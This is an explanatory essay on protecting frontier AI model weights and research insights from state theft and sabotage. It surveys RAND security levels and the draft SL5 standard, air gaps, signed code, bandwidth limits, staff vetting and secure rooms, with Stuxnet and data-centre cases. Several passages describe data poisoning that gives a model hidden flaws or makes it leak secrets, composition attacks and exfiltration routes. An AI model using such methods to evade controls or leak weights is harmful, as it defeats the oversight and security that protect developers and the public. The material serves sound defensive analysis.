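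The demonstrations show that an enclave can fail once an attacker gets to the hardware. The researchers already had physical access to the machines, so their work doesn't show that anyone could do the same in a guarded data centre. They also didn't steal a frontier model.

So the technical protection still depends on who controls the room where the servers are kept. Confidential computing appeals to companies that rent computers because it is meant to keep data private even from an attacker who has taken over the host, but the customer must still trust everyone who can open the server. RAND doubted that standard cloud services could meet SL4, which requires at least a separate room for the company's own machines. The SL5 draft adds vetted staff and specially built secure areas.

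### Air gaps and weight enclaves

An air gap removes the network connection that an attacker without physical access would try to use. Thiergart and colleagues want the whole SL5 network, where staff develop, train and use the most sensitive models, to have no link to the outside world. Encrypted lines can still join several buildings, including offices in San Francisco, so that all the computers on the network can communicate with each other without being able to reach the internet.

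Inside this network they put *weight enclaves*, a second layer of isolation around the computers that handle the weights directly. Unlike an enclave in confidential computing, which is part of a chip, a weight enclave may be a whole room of machines. Training, fine-tuning and running the model all happen inside, as does research that requires direct access to the weights. A researcher outside can send the model a question and read its answer, but cannot open the weight file. Most experiments also run outside, including those that AI systems design and carry out on their own.

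An intruder would have to get into the isolated network, then into the weight enclave, and then get the data out. That is much harder than breaking into an ordinary company, but an air gap isn't perfect. RAND cites a review of 15 years of state efforts to cross air gaps, as well as experiments that sent data out of isolated computers by radio or through a speaker. These channels are usually slow, so they are better suited to stealing a password than terabytes of weights.

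The more obvious way to get weights out is to carry them. Each weight enclave has to sit in a single building with no direct network link to any other, so people move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. RAND's rules for a completely isolated network require several people to approve anything that leaves, and cap the total at 50 gigabytes a month by all routes. At that rate, 2 terabytes would take 40 months to get out, if the reviewers approved every batch.

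An air gap is also very inconvenient for a business that sells access to its models over the internet. In 2024 RAND didn't think that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend any internet-connected system against a determined state. Thiergart wondered in her talk whether a company could let anyone use a model at all once it reached SL5. The draft largely leaves that question open. It focuses on models that a company uses internally, on the grounds that automated research will be worth more than paying customers. If that is wrong, companies will have a strong reason to keep their best models connected. RAND's later design for secure inference centres is meant to let them do so safely.

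### Running only signed code

Isolation doesn't help much if someone inside can run any program they like with access to the weights. RAND gives the example of a harmless-looking program that returns a single weight from a chosen position in the file. Someone who runs it enough times can copy the whole model.

Thiergart and colleagues therefore ban everything inside a weight enclave that isn't on an approved list. Staff test each program, then someone authorized to approve it adds a cryptographic signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The accelerator rejects the program if the signature is missing or the code has changed since signing, which hinders saboteurs as well as thieves.

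The approved list can still fail if an attacker runs individually safe programs in a sequence that leaks the weights, which the draft calls a *composition attack*. Current accelerators cannot prevent this. The Ascend-CC researchers worked on one remedy, in which the chip accepts approved operations only in an approved order. Another is to merge many small operations into one large block and check that it leaks nothing, alone or combined with other blocks. A laboratory could do the second without waiting for a chip manufacturer, but the programming would be harder.

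Signatures also depend on trustworthy signers and secure keys, because an attacker with a stolen key can sign anything. Thieves have repeatedly stolen or abused Microsoft's code-signing keys, which are supposed to keep malicious programs off Windows computers.

AI researchers may dislike this measure more than any other, because they are used to changing a few lines of code and seeing what happens, and they can't write and run code interactively in a weight enclave. RAND noted that much existing software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives full access to the weights, and that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they rely on so much outside code. The draft is less strict outside the weight enclaves, where researchers and AI systems can run unreviewed experiments in confined environments.

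### Limits on outbound bandwidth

The simplest measure is to make the connection out of the weight enclave very slow. This works because a model's weights are enormous and its answers are short. RAND suggests enforcing the limit in hardware, for example with a cable that can't carry much data. The limit then holds even if a hacker controls all the software and nobody notices the theft.

Here is an illustrative example. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes:

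- At 1 megabyte a second, a thief needs 2 million seconds to get them out, or about 23 days.
- At 10 kilobytes a second, the same theft takes about 6.3 years.

At the slower speed, the company has years to discover the thief, and the model will probably be obsolete before the thief has all of it. Yet 10 kilobytes holds well over a thousand words of English, which is plenty for a research team reading a model's answers but far too little for a chatbot with millions of users.

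But the thief may not need all 2 terabytes. RAND warns that a rougher copy, with only 4 bits for each weight, can still perform decently. If the original uses 16 bits, that cuts the 6.3 years to about 19 months. Many models are also made of separate parts called experts, and stealing only some of them might give the thief dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth of the full size. At 10 kilobytes a second, a thief could take that much in less than eight months, so a careful company would choose a much lower limit.

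RAND's own limits are stricter. At SL4, the total data leaving over all connections each year should be no more than about 5% of the size of the weights. For the model in the example, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3 kilobytes a second, so a full copy would take 20 years. RAND says setting the threshold accurately needs more research.

At SL3, RAND would let a company give approved researchers a quota instead, such as 1 gigabyte of output a month. One dishonest researcher would need more than 160 years to take 2 terabytes. Fifty working together, or one spy with fifty stolen accounts, could do it in 40 months, so RAND also wants a fixed limit on the number of accounts.

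RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both sides could be right about different companies, because a limit that barely affects a closed research project would make it impossible to run a popular public service.

Thiergart and colleagues side with the supporters but leave each company to choose a limit that suits the size of its model and the attackers it expects. To make the most of a slow connection, they suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or sending out only summaries of results. The most capable model could also plan an experiment and leave the details to a weaker model outside the weight enclave.

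All of these limits depend on models staying large. If a much smaller model became dangerous, a thief could copy it out through a connection that would take years to transmit one of today's models. The limits also don't protect small secrets. Thiergart pointed out that a valuable training method may take up only a few lines of code, which makes it much harder to guard than the weights. A rival who stole it would still need to train a model, but could do so faster and more cheaply.

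### The effect on kinetic strikes

None of these measures makes a building harder to destroy, and an air-gapped data centre needs as much electricity and cooling as any other. Unlike RAND's 2024 report, the SL5 draft includes availability among its goals. But the attackers it describes use insiders, tampered equipment, break-ins, networks, leaked signals and malicious data, not bombs or missiles.

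On the sorting test, these measures protect well against theft and offer almost no protection against kinetic strikes. Some may even make the effects of a strike slightly worse. At SL5, RAND calls for no back-up system for recovering a lost key, so a key lost in a strike would be lost permanently. RAND also tells staff to follow the security rules even when the system is down, so they couldn't connect an outside device to fix an urgent fault, which could slow repairs after an attack. Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet settled how to provide spares for encryption devices that cut the connection when they fail.

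| Measure | What it does against theft | Main weakness | Effect on a kinetic strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption in storage and transit | Makes stolen disks and tapped cables useless | Stolen keys, and weights in use | None, but a lost key can make surviving copies useless |
| Confidential computing | Hides weights in use from a hacked host | Physical access to the server | None |
| Air gap and weight enclaves | Remove the route from the internet and keep most staff away from the weights | People and drives that cross the gap | None, but strict isolation may slow repairs |
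| Signed code only | Blocks programs written to copy the weights | Stolen signing keys, poor review, composition attacks | None |
| Limits on outbound bandwidth | Make a full copy take years | Smaller or compressed models, and drives carried out by hand | None |

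## Personnel vetting, guards and secure rooms

Encryption, air gaps and signed code all depend on the people who hold the signing keys, carry encrypted drives between buildings and open the servers for repairs. An intelligence service that can't break the encryption may be able to recruit one of these people, get its own agent hired or send someone in dressed as a janitor. A laboratory can make this harder with background checks, rules against working alone, guards, and rooms like those where governments keep intelligence secrets.

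### Screening and watching staff

Thiergart and colleagues, who drafted the SL5 standard, want companies to give every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on how much access it gives to the most sensitive models and the systems that protect them. The lowest level, SenL-1, covers ordinary office work, and the highest, SenL-5, covers custodians, who handle the weights.

| Level | Background check | What the employee accepts |
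|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A long disclosure form, checked against records that a private company may lawfully use | Secrecy and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | The same, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Also giving notice of travel, and needing a second person's approval for critical operations |
| SenL-5 | The same as SenL-4 | Also special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving the company |

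The disclosure form is modeled on the SF-86, the US government's security clearance application. Companies would repeat the check every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, or sooner if someone moves to a more sensitive job or monitoring finds a problem.

At the lowest two levels, the company monitors custodians by periodically searching criminal records and auditing computer accounts. At SenL-5, it closely watches what custodians do on the systems that hold the weights. Security staff also work with personnel managers and lawyers, because some kinds of insider crime often follow quarrels with colleagues or other signs of discontent. If the warning signs mount, the company can suspend the person's access.

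Thiergart and colleagues describe the scheme as the strongest imitation of government clearances that a private company can manage, but they list its adequacy as an open question. The remedies they suggest all involve the state, through classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information, or new legal powers. They also haven't settled how to screen foreign staff to the same standard, or how much monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois. California's rules matter a great deal because OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered there.

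Government vetting sometimes misses spies too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) mentions two American spies, Ana Montes, who acted out of political conviction, and Robert Hanssen, who wanted money. Montes worked for military intelligence and Hanssen for the FBI, so both had passed the kind of checks that AI companies can only imitate, yet each spied for more than a decade.

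### Two-person rules

Since vetting won't catch every insider threat, Thiergart and colleagues would not let anyone handle the weights alone. Two people must approve critical operations, and at least one of them must be a custodian if the operation involves the weights. A company can enforce two-person approval by splitting a cryptographic key between two people, so that neither part works without the other.

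Only people with SenL-5 clearance may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and visiting repair technicians, needs an escort throughout.

How much this helps depends on how many custodians there are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each one has a 1% chance of secretly working for a foreign state, independently of the others:

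- With 20 custodians, there is an 18% chance that at least one is a spy, but less than a 2% chance that at least two are.
- With 200 custodians, the chance of at least one spy is 87%, and the chance of at least two is about 60%.

Two spies would still have to find each other and get onto the same shift. But a foreign service that has recruited one custodian can ask that person whom to approach next, so the chances of recruiting each custodian aren't independent. A company can make collusion harder by regularly changing which custodians work together.

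The experts whom RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed particularly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the company cuts this number drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. The first group has the stronger case, at least against states that put real effort into recruiting, because the chance that one of them recruits an insider rises with the number of people who have access. The cut has far fewer drawbacks if most researchers can work outside the weight enclaves.

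### Secrets small enough to remember

Although no one can memorise a frontier model's weights, a good researcher can remember how to train a better model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such knowledge *algorithmic insights*, meaning the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. Their report extends RAND's work on weights to these insights, with a parallel scale of five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5).

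Such insights are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months, roughly a threefold efficiency gain each year. A thief still needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen technique, but the technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights go out of date.

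Encryption can protect a file that describes a technique, but not the memory of the person who invented it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights. They took 38 from the earlier work on weights and added six, five of which need no hacking at all:

- drawing secrets out of an employee in friendly conversation
- learning them from former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
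- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

The sixth is poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

Crude methods can work well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which testers tried to obtain sensitive information simply by looking around. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The report's experts also thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees, who may not realise that what they remember is a trade secret.

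Vetting and rules of conduct can reduce these risks, but they intrude more on staff's lives at each higher security level. At ISL3, a company screens new hires and monitors its computers for unusual behaviour. At ISL4, it also restricts foreign travel, has staff report relationships, and reviews what they publish. It makes them take holidays, partly because irregularities tend to surface while someone else is doing their job. At ISL5, people working on the most sensitive insights need government clearance or an equivalent, can't work from home, and might live on site.

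The main defence is to divide knowledge so that each person knows only part of it. A planted agent may still pass every check, but will learn only one team's secrets. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that dividing knowledge is especially hard in AI research, which often depends on combining ideas from different areas.

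Their evidence comes largely from 20 specialists, who took part in a workshop in May 2025 or answered separately. Three had expertise in human intelligence, or spying through people, and only one in AI research. The group was therefore better placed to judge how spies work than how much the rules would slow researchers. Experts with an intelligence background mostly thought the expensive physical measures were essential against states, while some from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether they were necessary or worth the money.

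Strict vetting also makes it harder for rivals to see a company's progress, which MAIM's deterrent depends on. An employee who can explain a new training method can probably also tell a foreign government what the company is building and how far it has got. A limit on outgoing data would still let a spy send a short report, but vetting aims to keep spies out altogether, so it is much harder to reconcile with MAIM.

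### Rooms built for intelligence secrets

Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) is the American standard for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Thiergart and colleagues base their building rules on it. They call any area with access to the protected network a *Red Zone*, which includes the researchers' offices as well as the server halls.

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone must form a continuous shell, with no gaps where pipes, ducts and cables pass through. The shell must also muffle speech. Windows are allowed only if safety codes require them, and they must not open and must be shielded against radio signals and light. One reason to block light is that video can reveal speech. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of everyday objects,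 such as a crisp packet, vibrating with the sound.

Every entrance has two interlocking doors with a small space between them. Sensors and identity checks there stop an intruder from following an employee in or using a borrowed badge.

Shielding protects against *TEMPEST* attacks, in which a spy picks up faint signals from electronic equipment. The room needs a barrier against radio waves and conditioned power, so that nobody can learn anything from fluctuations on the power line. Wireless devices aren't allowed. Thiergart and colleagues add shielded racks for the computers that process the most sensitive models. The racks must weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power, over a wide range of frequencies. They aren't sure that racks need the full specification.

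A spy is more likely to recover an encryption key than the weights themselves from leaked signals, because a key is only a few dozen characters long. The key could then unlock a copy of the weights that the spy obtained some other way.

Secure rooms have alarms on the entrances and motion sensors inside. Someone must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material lies open in the room, or within 15 minutes if it is in approved locked containers. A hall of running servers presumably falls under the 5-minute limit, since nobody can lock the machines away at night.

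An AI company would certify its own rooms through its chief security officer or a site security manager. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The worry is fair because a security chief may be reluctant to close an expensive building that the company needs for its next model.

They also let a company choose among the ICD 705 rules according to whether it is worried only about theft of weights and keys, or also about sabotage, stolen ideas and AI systems that act on their own. They don't specify which rules apply in each case, but soundproofing is an obvious candidate for the broader set of threats. It does a lot to protect a conversation about a new algorithm but almost nothing to protect the weights, which can't be stolen by overhearing a conversation. A company willing to risk its research secrets could leave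 out soundproofing without making weight theft much easier.

### Guards, armed break-ins and soldiers

RAND's guarding requirements increase with each security level. At SL2, guards must let only authorized people into the data centre and keep a record of visitors. At SL3, the site must be guarded or locked at all times, with frequent searches for intruders and routine searches for planted devices.

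SL4 calls for more guards and electronic surveillance, a detailed record of all access, and a ban on devices near the weights. It also calls for tests in which a hired team tries to beat the physical defences. SL5 adds still more guards, supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous device inspections, and personal protection for executives and others who handle sensitive material. In its overview of the levels, RAND describes the extra guarding only by comparison with the level below, so a company has to work out how many guards it needs and whether to arm them.

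Spies normally want to get in unnoticed, but both reports also list two openly violent routes to theft. The first is an armed break-in, which alerts the owner at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe it as a version of ordinary physical intrusion that takes better-trained agents, who use violence if necessary, and say it costs much more and is much riskier.

The second is a military takeover, in which soldiers seize the whole site. The report's example is the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when the army sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country. Nobody stole a frontier model there, and the army was acting in its own country, where company guards had little hope of resisting. A company in that position would do better to make the weights unreadable before the soldiers reach them. RAND warned in 2024 that its analysis mostly assumed secret theft by a foreign state, and that weights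 would be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home.

Against a smaller group, the defence depends largely on how quickly guards arrive. An intruder who reached a readable copy of a model with 2 terabytes of weights and could copy 1 gigabyte a second would need 33 minutes to take all of it. Guards who arrived after five minutes would limit the theft to 300 gigabytes. That is much better than losing the whole model, but it could still be serious if part of a model turns out to be useful to a thief.

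Saboteurs who come to blow up the servers may need only a minute or two, so they have to be stopped before they get in. A quick response is therefore more useful against thieves.

### Intruders and bombs

Vetting, two-person rules and double doors do well on the first part of the sorting test because they make it harder for a thief to get near the weights. Vetting and two-person rules also hinder covert sabotage by insiders. None of these measures protects against a missile, and neither does the shielding that blocks radio waves.

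Some physical features are harder to sort, because they may help against both intruders and explosions. It matters a great deal how a bomb arrives. Guards and gates can keep out a bomb that someone carries or drives, but not one that flies over the fence. The grades below are rough judgements based on how each feature works:

| Feature | Thief or armed intruder | Bomb in a vehicle | Missile |
|---|---|---|---|
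| Distance from the fence | Some help | Strong, if the vehicle stays outside | None |
| Vehicle barriers | Little | Strong, with enough distance behind them | None |
| Blast-rated doors | Some help | Some help | Some help against a near miss |
| Armed guards | Strong against a small group | Some help | None |
| Thick walls | Some help | Some help to strong | Depends on the weapon |

Distance between the fence and the building gives guards more time to notice an intruder, weakens leaked signals and makes eavesdropping harder. One handheld directional microphone that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention has an advertised range of 150 metres, so a fence 200 metres away would keep it out of range. Distance helps even more against a bomb outside the fence, though it gives no protection against a missile that hits the roof. By a standard engineering rule, doubling the distance from a bomb means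 it takes about eight times as much explosive to produce the same peak pressure at the building.

Vehicle barriers are useful mainly because they preserve that distance. Testers rate them by crashing a vehicle of a given weight into them at a given speed and measuring how far it gets. The rating doesn't measure whether the building would survive if the vehicle exploded. Barriers do little to stop a thief who is on foot or has a valid badge, and they barely limit a rival state's ability to strike the laboratory if it has missiles.

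Blast-rated doors are closer to hardening. Engineers rate them by how much pressure they can take and for how long, but rate security doors by how long someone with tools needs to get through. A heavy blast door may do well on both measures, but a company that only wants to keep thieves out can buy a security door. The SL5 draft follows this logic. Thiergart and colleagues list five topics from the ICD 705 rules (perimeter construction, intrusion detection, access control, soundproofing and shielding), and none of them is blast resistance.

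Armed guards can stop a small raiding party, whether it has come to steal the weights or destroy the machines, and they can turn away a suspicious truck, but they can't stop a missile. Guards also need vetting, because they know the routines and can get close to the equipment.

Thick walls are the hardest measure to classify. Secrecy requires a continuous shell that muffles sound, which doesn't take very thick concrete. Extra thickness slows down someone trying to cut through, but it also protects the servers from an explosion outside, so an observer can't easily tell which purpose the owner had in mind. A heavily reinforced roof is clearer evidence that the owner is preparing for a strike, because a missile is much more likely than a thief to come from above.

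## Theft protections that also block covert sabotage

Some protections are harder to classify than a reinforced roof or a limit on outgoing data, so states cannot simply allow computer security and forbid fortification.

That rule fails because covert sabotage and overt cyberattacks also come through computers and the people who run them. A company that secures its network against thieves also keeps out a rival who wants to secretly ruin a training run. Thiergart and colleagues expect hostile states to want either to acquire the most advanced models or to stop a rival from having them, so they planned the draft SL5 standard to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability together.

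### Ways in and ways out

Limits on outbound data do nothing to stop sabotage, because malicious code is inbound and may be tiny. Encrypting stored weights helps prevent theft but also does little to stop sabotage.

Thiergart and colleagues want encryption between machines to detect changes to data as well as hide it, so that someone who taps a cable can't secretly alter what passes through. In confidential computing, the signature check on a chip's firmware (its basic software) stops a thief from switching off the chip's other defences. It also stops a saboteur from installing corrupted firmware, which can permanently disable the chip.

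Air gaps keep out remote attackers, whether they want to steal the weights or sabotage them. A ban on unsigned code blocks programs that corrupt the weights as well as those that copy them. Two-person rules prevent a custodian acting alone from copying the weights or secretly altering them.

Data screening is aimed mostly at sabotage. An enemy could plant examples in outside training data that give the model a hidden flaw. Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data held in a separate staging area until automatic checks clear it, with people reviewing whatever the checks flag. The company would also record which version of the detector screened each batch, so it can repeat the check when detectors improve. Screening may prevent some theft too, since poisoned data could make a model leak secrets. But they concede in their draft that today's best detectors are inadequate against sophisticated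 attackers, and they don't know whether the necessary breakthroughs will come.

Inspecting parts helps against both thieves and saboteurs. Someone who alters a chip in the factory can get around every protection the company adds later. Thiergart and colleagues therefore call for X-rays and electrical tests of critical hardware. They also want companies to buy from several suppliers where possible, which protects availability if one supplier fails or turns hostile.

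These grades are rough judgements, for an attacker with a state's resources:

| Measure | Theft | Covert sabotage | Overt cyberattack | Spying on the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption in storage | Some help | Little | None | Little |
| Limits on outbound data | Strong | None | None | Little |
| Confidential computing with signed firmware | Some help | Some help | Little | Little |
| Air gap | Strong | Strong against remote attackers | Strong | Strong against remote spies |
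| Signed code only | Strong | Strong | Some help | Some help |
| Vetting and two-person rules | Strong | Strong against insiders | Some help | Strong |
| Data screening | Little | Some help | Little | None |
| Inspection of parts | Some help | Some help | Some help | Some help |

A laboratory could try to rely on the measures in the first two rows and leave itself open to sabotage. This might work fairly well against remote hackers, but not against an employee who walks out with a drive. Stopping that employee takes vetting, two-person rules and searches, which also stop saboteurs. Theft protection is therefore harder to separate from sabotage protection when the thief works for the company than when the thief is remote.

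### Stuxnet and the isolated plant at Natanz

In the best-known sabotage of an isolated site, the Stuxnet malware apparently broke centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. These fast-spinning machines raise the proportion of the kind of uranium needed for reactor fuel or, after much more enrichment, for bombs.

Albright, Brannan and Walrond work at the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that studies nuclear proliferation. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), they used the quarterly reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited the plant, to estimate the damage.

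Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009, its most up to then, in groups of 164 called cascades. Most of the trouble was in one section of 18 cascades. Twelve of these were enriching uranium in June 2009 but only six in November, and by February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18. Altogether, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of the peak number.

The damage kept cascades out of use for months, according to the institute's follow-up study of February 2011, which the Iran Times quotes. Yet the plant as a whole produced enriched uranium faster between November 2009 and February 2010 than before, and kept up the higher rate afterwards. Up to 10% of Iran's centrifuges broke each year anyway, so the plant's designers had made them quick to replace. The follow-up study concluded that Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped slow its expansion,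 but didn't delay the build-up of enriched uranium.

A thousand centrifuges may still have been a serious loss. The institute thought Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 in total. About 9,000 were installed and another 1,000 had already broken in routine use, which left enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more, so Stuxnet used up between a fifth and a half of the reserve. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reports that the institute called the effect "significant".

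The inspectors counted machines but didn't establish why they broke. In 2010 Albright and colleagues called their assessment preliminary. They noted that a batch of badly made centrifuges might have explained the failures, and they couldn't confirm that Natanz used the kind of equipment Stuxnet was written to attack. But settings in the code closely matched Iran's centrifuges, and President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that hostile software had caused problems with a limited number of them. A later chapter from the Project on Nuclear Issues treats Stuxnet as the established cause. Other effects are less certain. In *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) raised the possibility that Stuxnet caused an unexplained halt to enrichment in November 2010, but couldn't establish whether it did.

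The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so someone must have carried the Stuxnet malware in, perhaps without knowing it. An air gap therefore makes sabotage slower and less certain to succeed, but doesn't make a site safe from it on its own. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet could have taken months to get from the first infected computers to the plant's controls.

An SL5 laboratory would have many protections besides an air gap, including signed code, checks on incoming data and close supervision of anyone carrying a drive. Stuxnet is evidence about how well isolation works, but no comparable case shows how all the SL5 measures would perform together.

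The case also suggests that covert sabotage was never as powerful as MAIM might need. An attacker with detailed knowledge of the target broke about a tenth of the machines, yet production still rose. A training run might be easier to spoil than centrifuges, because a subtle error could spread into the saved copies before anyone noticed. But engineers who find a clean copy can go back to it and lose only the work done since it was saved.

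### How exposed AI data centres are

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) claims that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion AI data centre out of action for more than six months. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security.

They spent a year on the report and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and researchers at AI companies. In November 2024 they toured one large AI data centre with a team of former special forces and intelligence personnel.

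Their headline figure combines two estimates from that visit. A former operator thought that someone with the right parts could destroy a key component for under $20,000. When they asked the site's head of security how long repairs would take, he answered, "A year? Six months at least." The published version doesn't name either man, the site or the component, and the method is blacked out. Withholding these details is sensible for safety, but it means outsiders can't check the claim. Nobody carried out the attack, and the repair estimate was given on the spot. The brothers add that simple, inexpensive additions could block the least expensive versions of the attack, so some sites may have fixed the problem since.

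Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, adds some detail, though he too saw only a redacted copy. The Harrises told him they had learned of two earlier attacks. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from an AI data centre belonging to a leading American technology company. In the other, attackers targeted a single component and failed, but the attack would have shut the whole site for months if it had succeeded. Perrigo gives no company names, dates or places.

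He also asked for outside reactions. OpenAI replied that the report's claims about AI companies' security "appear outdated". Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, pointed out that criminal gangs had hacked Nvidia and that Chinese intelligence was far more capable than those gangs. Allen's example supports the warning about theft but doesn't show whether $20,000 could disable a data centre.

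Repairs might take so long because many critical parts for power and cooling are on back order for years, and Chinese companies make a large share of them. Long waits for equipment such as transformers are a matter of public record. Harris and Harris predict that Chinese deliveries will slow down "mysteriously" if a race to superintelligence gets serious.

If Harris and Harris are right about the cheap attack, a company could spend heavily on RAND's measures against theft and still lose its data centre to a small team. This would suit supporters of MAIM, but the brothers want to deter such attacks. They think American sites can't be impenetrable but should be secure enough for the government to trace any attack to its source and threaten retaliation.

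Better security also makes covert sabotage harder by making it easier to trace. The SL5 draft calls for tamper-evident logs, which show whether someone has altered the record of what the machines did. Even if these logs don't prevent an attack, they may reveal that a fault was deliberate. That risk of exposure would give a rival who was counting on secrecy reason to reconsider.

National security professionals whom the brothers interviewed described one way theft and sabotage could be linked. Chinese spies inside an American lab could see that it is close to superintelligence, copy what they need to reproduce the work, and then sabotage the original in a way that China can deny. They would use the same access for both, so a company that cut off that access to prevent theft would also block the sabotage.

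Newer assessments agree that AI sites are vulnerable but don't estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. ARI (2026), an American policy group, warns that attackers could take AI systems offline or spread malicious code unseen while the systems appear to work. *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), from the American Security Project, says no US federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on data centres. IAPS, the think tank that warned about underfunded defences, consulted 21 experts and found no security standard specifically for AI data centres. All three groups want the government to do more, which gives them some reason to stress the weaknesses.

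### How better security could push a rival towards missiles

Suppose a rival state wants to disable an AI project. It tries covert sabotage first, then an overt cyberattack if that fails, and launches missiles only if both fail. The success rates in the first three rows below are invented for illustration. The other rows are calculated from them, assuming one attempt doesn't change the next one's chance of success.

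| | Ordinary security | Strong security |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage works, if tried | 60% | 10% |
| Overt cyberattack works, if tried | 70% | 40% |
| Kinetic strike works, if tried | 90% | 90% |
| Covert sabotage disables the project | 60% | 10% |
| Overt cyberattack disables it | 28% | 36% |
| Kinetic strike disables it | 11% | 49% |
| Nothing works | 1% | 5% |

Strong security lowers the rival's total chance of disabling the project only from 99% to 95%, but it greatly changes the likely method. With ordinary security, the rival has a 12% chance (40% of 30%) of reaching the point where missiles are its only remaining option. With strong security, that chance is 54% (90% of 60%), and a missile strike becomes the most likely way for the project to end.

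If a rival would never bomb another nuclear power, good computer security cuts its chance of disabling the project from 88% to 46%. If it would go ahead with missiles one time in five, the chance falls from 90% to 56%. Good security therefore weakens the deterrent most against a cautious rival, while a reckless one is nearly as dangerous as before and more likely to start a war.

Barnett and Scher argue that a standoff based on sabotage would be more stable if the possible responses had no large jumps in severity. Strong security creates such a jump by removing most of the options less severe than a missile strike. They also say repeated sabotage might stop working as each side used up its methods and the other fixed the weaknesses. The situation in the first column may therefore be temporary, even if no company ever reaches SL5.

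The example ignores that a failed attempt at covert sabotage would probably alert the owner and make the next attack harder. It also ignores that a rival in a hurry might skip the milder steps, and that one that only wanted a delay might stop after a partial success. Different numbers would give different results, but kinetic strikes become relatively more important whenever security reduces the other two success rates without changing theirs.

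### Exposed power and cooling

One reply is that those two success rates wouldn't fall so far. A data centre needs electricity and cooling, and much of the equipment that supplies them is outside the secure network. A rival who can't access the model may still be able to stop the machines it runs on. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to isolate the power, cooling and fire suppression that secure areas share.

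In April 2021 the Natanz plant lost power in an apparent act of sabotage. In Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, David Albright explains that operators can usually restore power quickly. But he says a sudden loss of both main and backup power would have destroyed some centrifuges, because they have to slow down gradually.

AI chips are less delicate. After a sudden power cut, a company would typically lose the work done since the last saved copy and some time restarting. To stop a project for long, an attacker would have to break something that takes months to replace, so the long waits for replacements that Harris and Harris describe matter more than the blackout.

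If exposed power and cooling keep the success rate of covert sabotage at 30% and that of an overt cyberattack at 60%, despite strong security elsewhere, the rival's chance of needing missiles falls from 54% to 28%. An overt cyberattack becomes the most likely way to disable the project. The reply is therefore a serious one, provided that an outage lasts long enough to count as disabling the project.

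It also depends on the owner leaving the power and cooling exposed. A company worried only about theft might do so, but one that follows the SL5 draft is also trying to protect availability, so it is unlikely to overlook its generators. Unless states agree on rules about power supplies, this weakness will probably shrink as sites become more secure. An attack on the power supply could also cut off electricity to homes and hospitals on the same grid.

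### Inspectors in place of spies

Strong security also deprives a rival of its spies. Besides stealing things and preparing attacks, spies can report that a project is going badly, or that an enormous new data centre is used only to answer customers' questions. A nervous government that learns this might decide not to attack the site.

Harris and Harris believe all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or hackers inside. They suggest that China may sometimes know more about OpenAI's progress than the US government does, because American agencies can't freely spy on American companies. Their evidence comes largely from anonymous sources, but SL5 is meant to end whatever access China has.

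A government that loses its sources has to judge from the outside what a site is doing. Suppose a rival has learned that one of ten large sites is running an intelligence recursion, but has no good source inside who could find out which. It would have to attack all ten, guess, or wait.

Inspection could replace some of what the spies provided. The inspections at Natanz suggest that a state can reveal a lot about its progress and still keep technical secrets. The IAEA's quarterly reports let outsiders follow how many centrifuges Iran had and how much uranium it enriched, in enough detail for Albright and colleagues to trace the damage from an attack that Iran was playing down. Yet Iran never let the inspectors look closely enough at the control equipment to learn exactly what it was.

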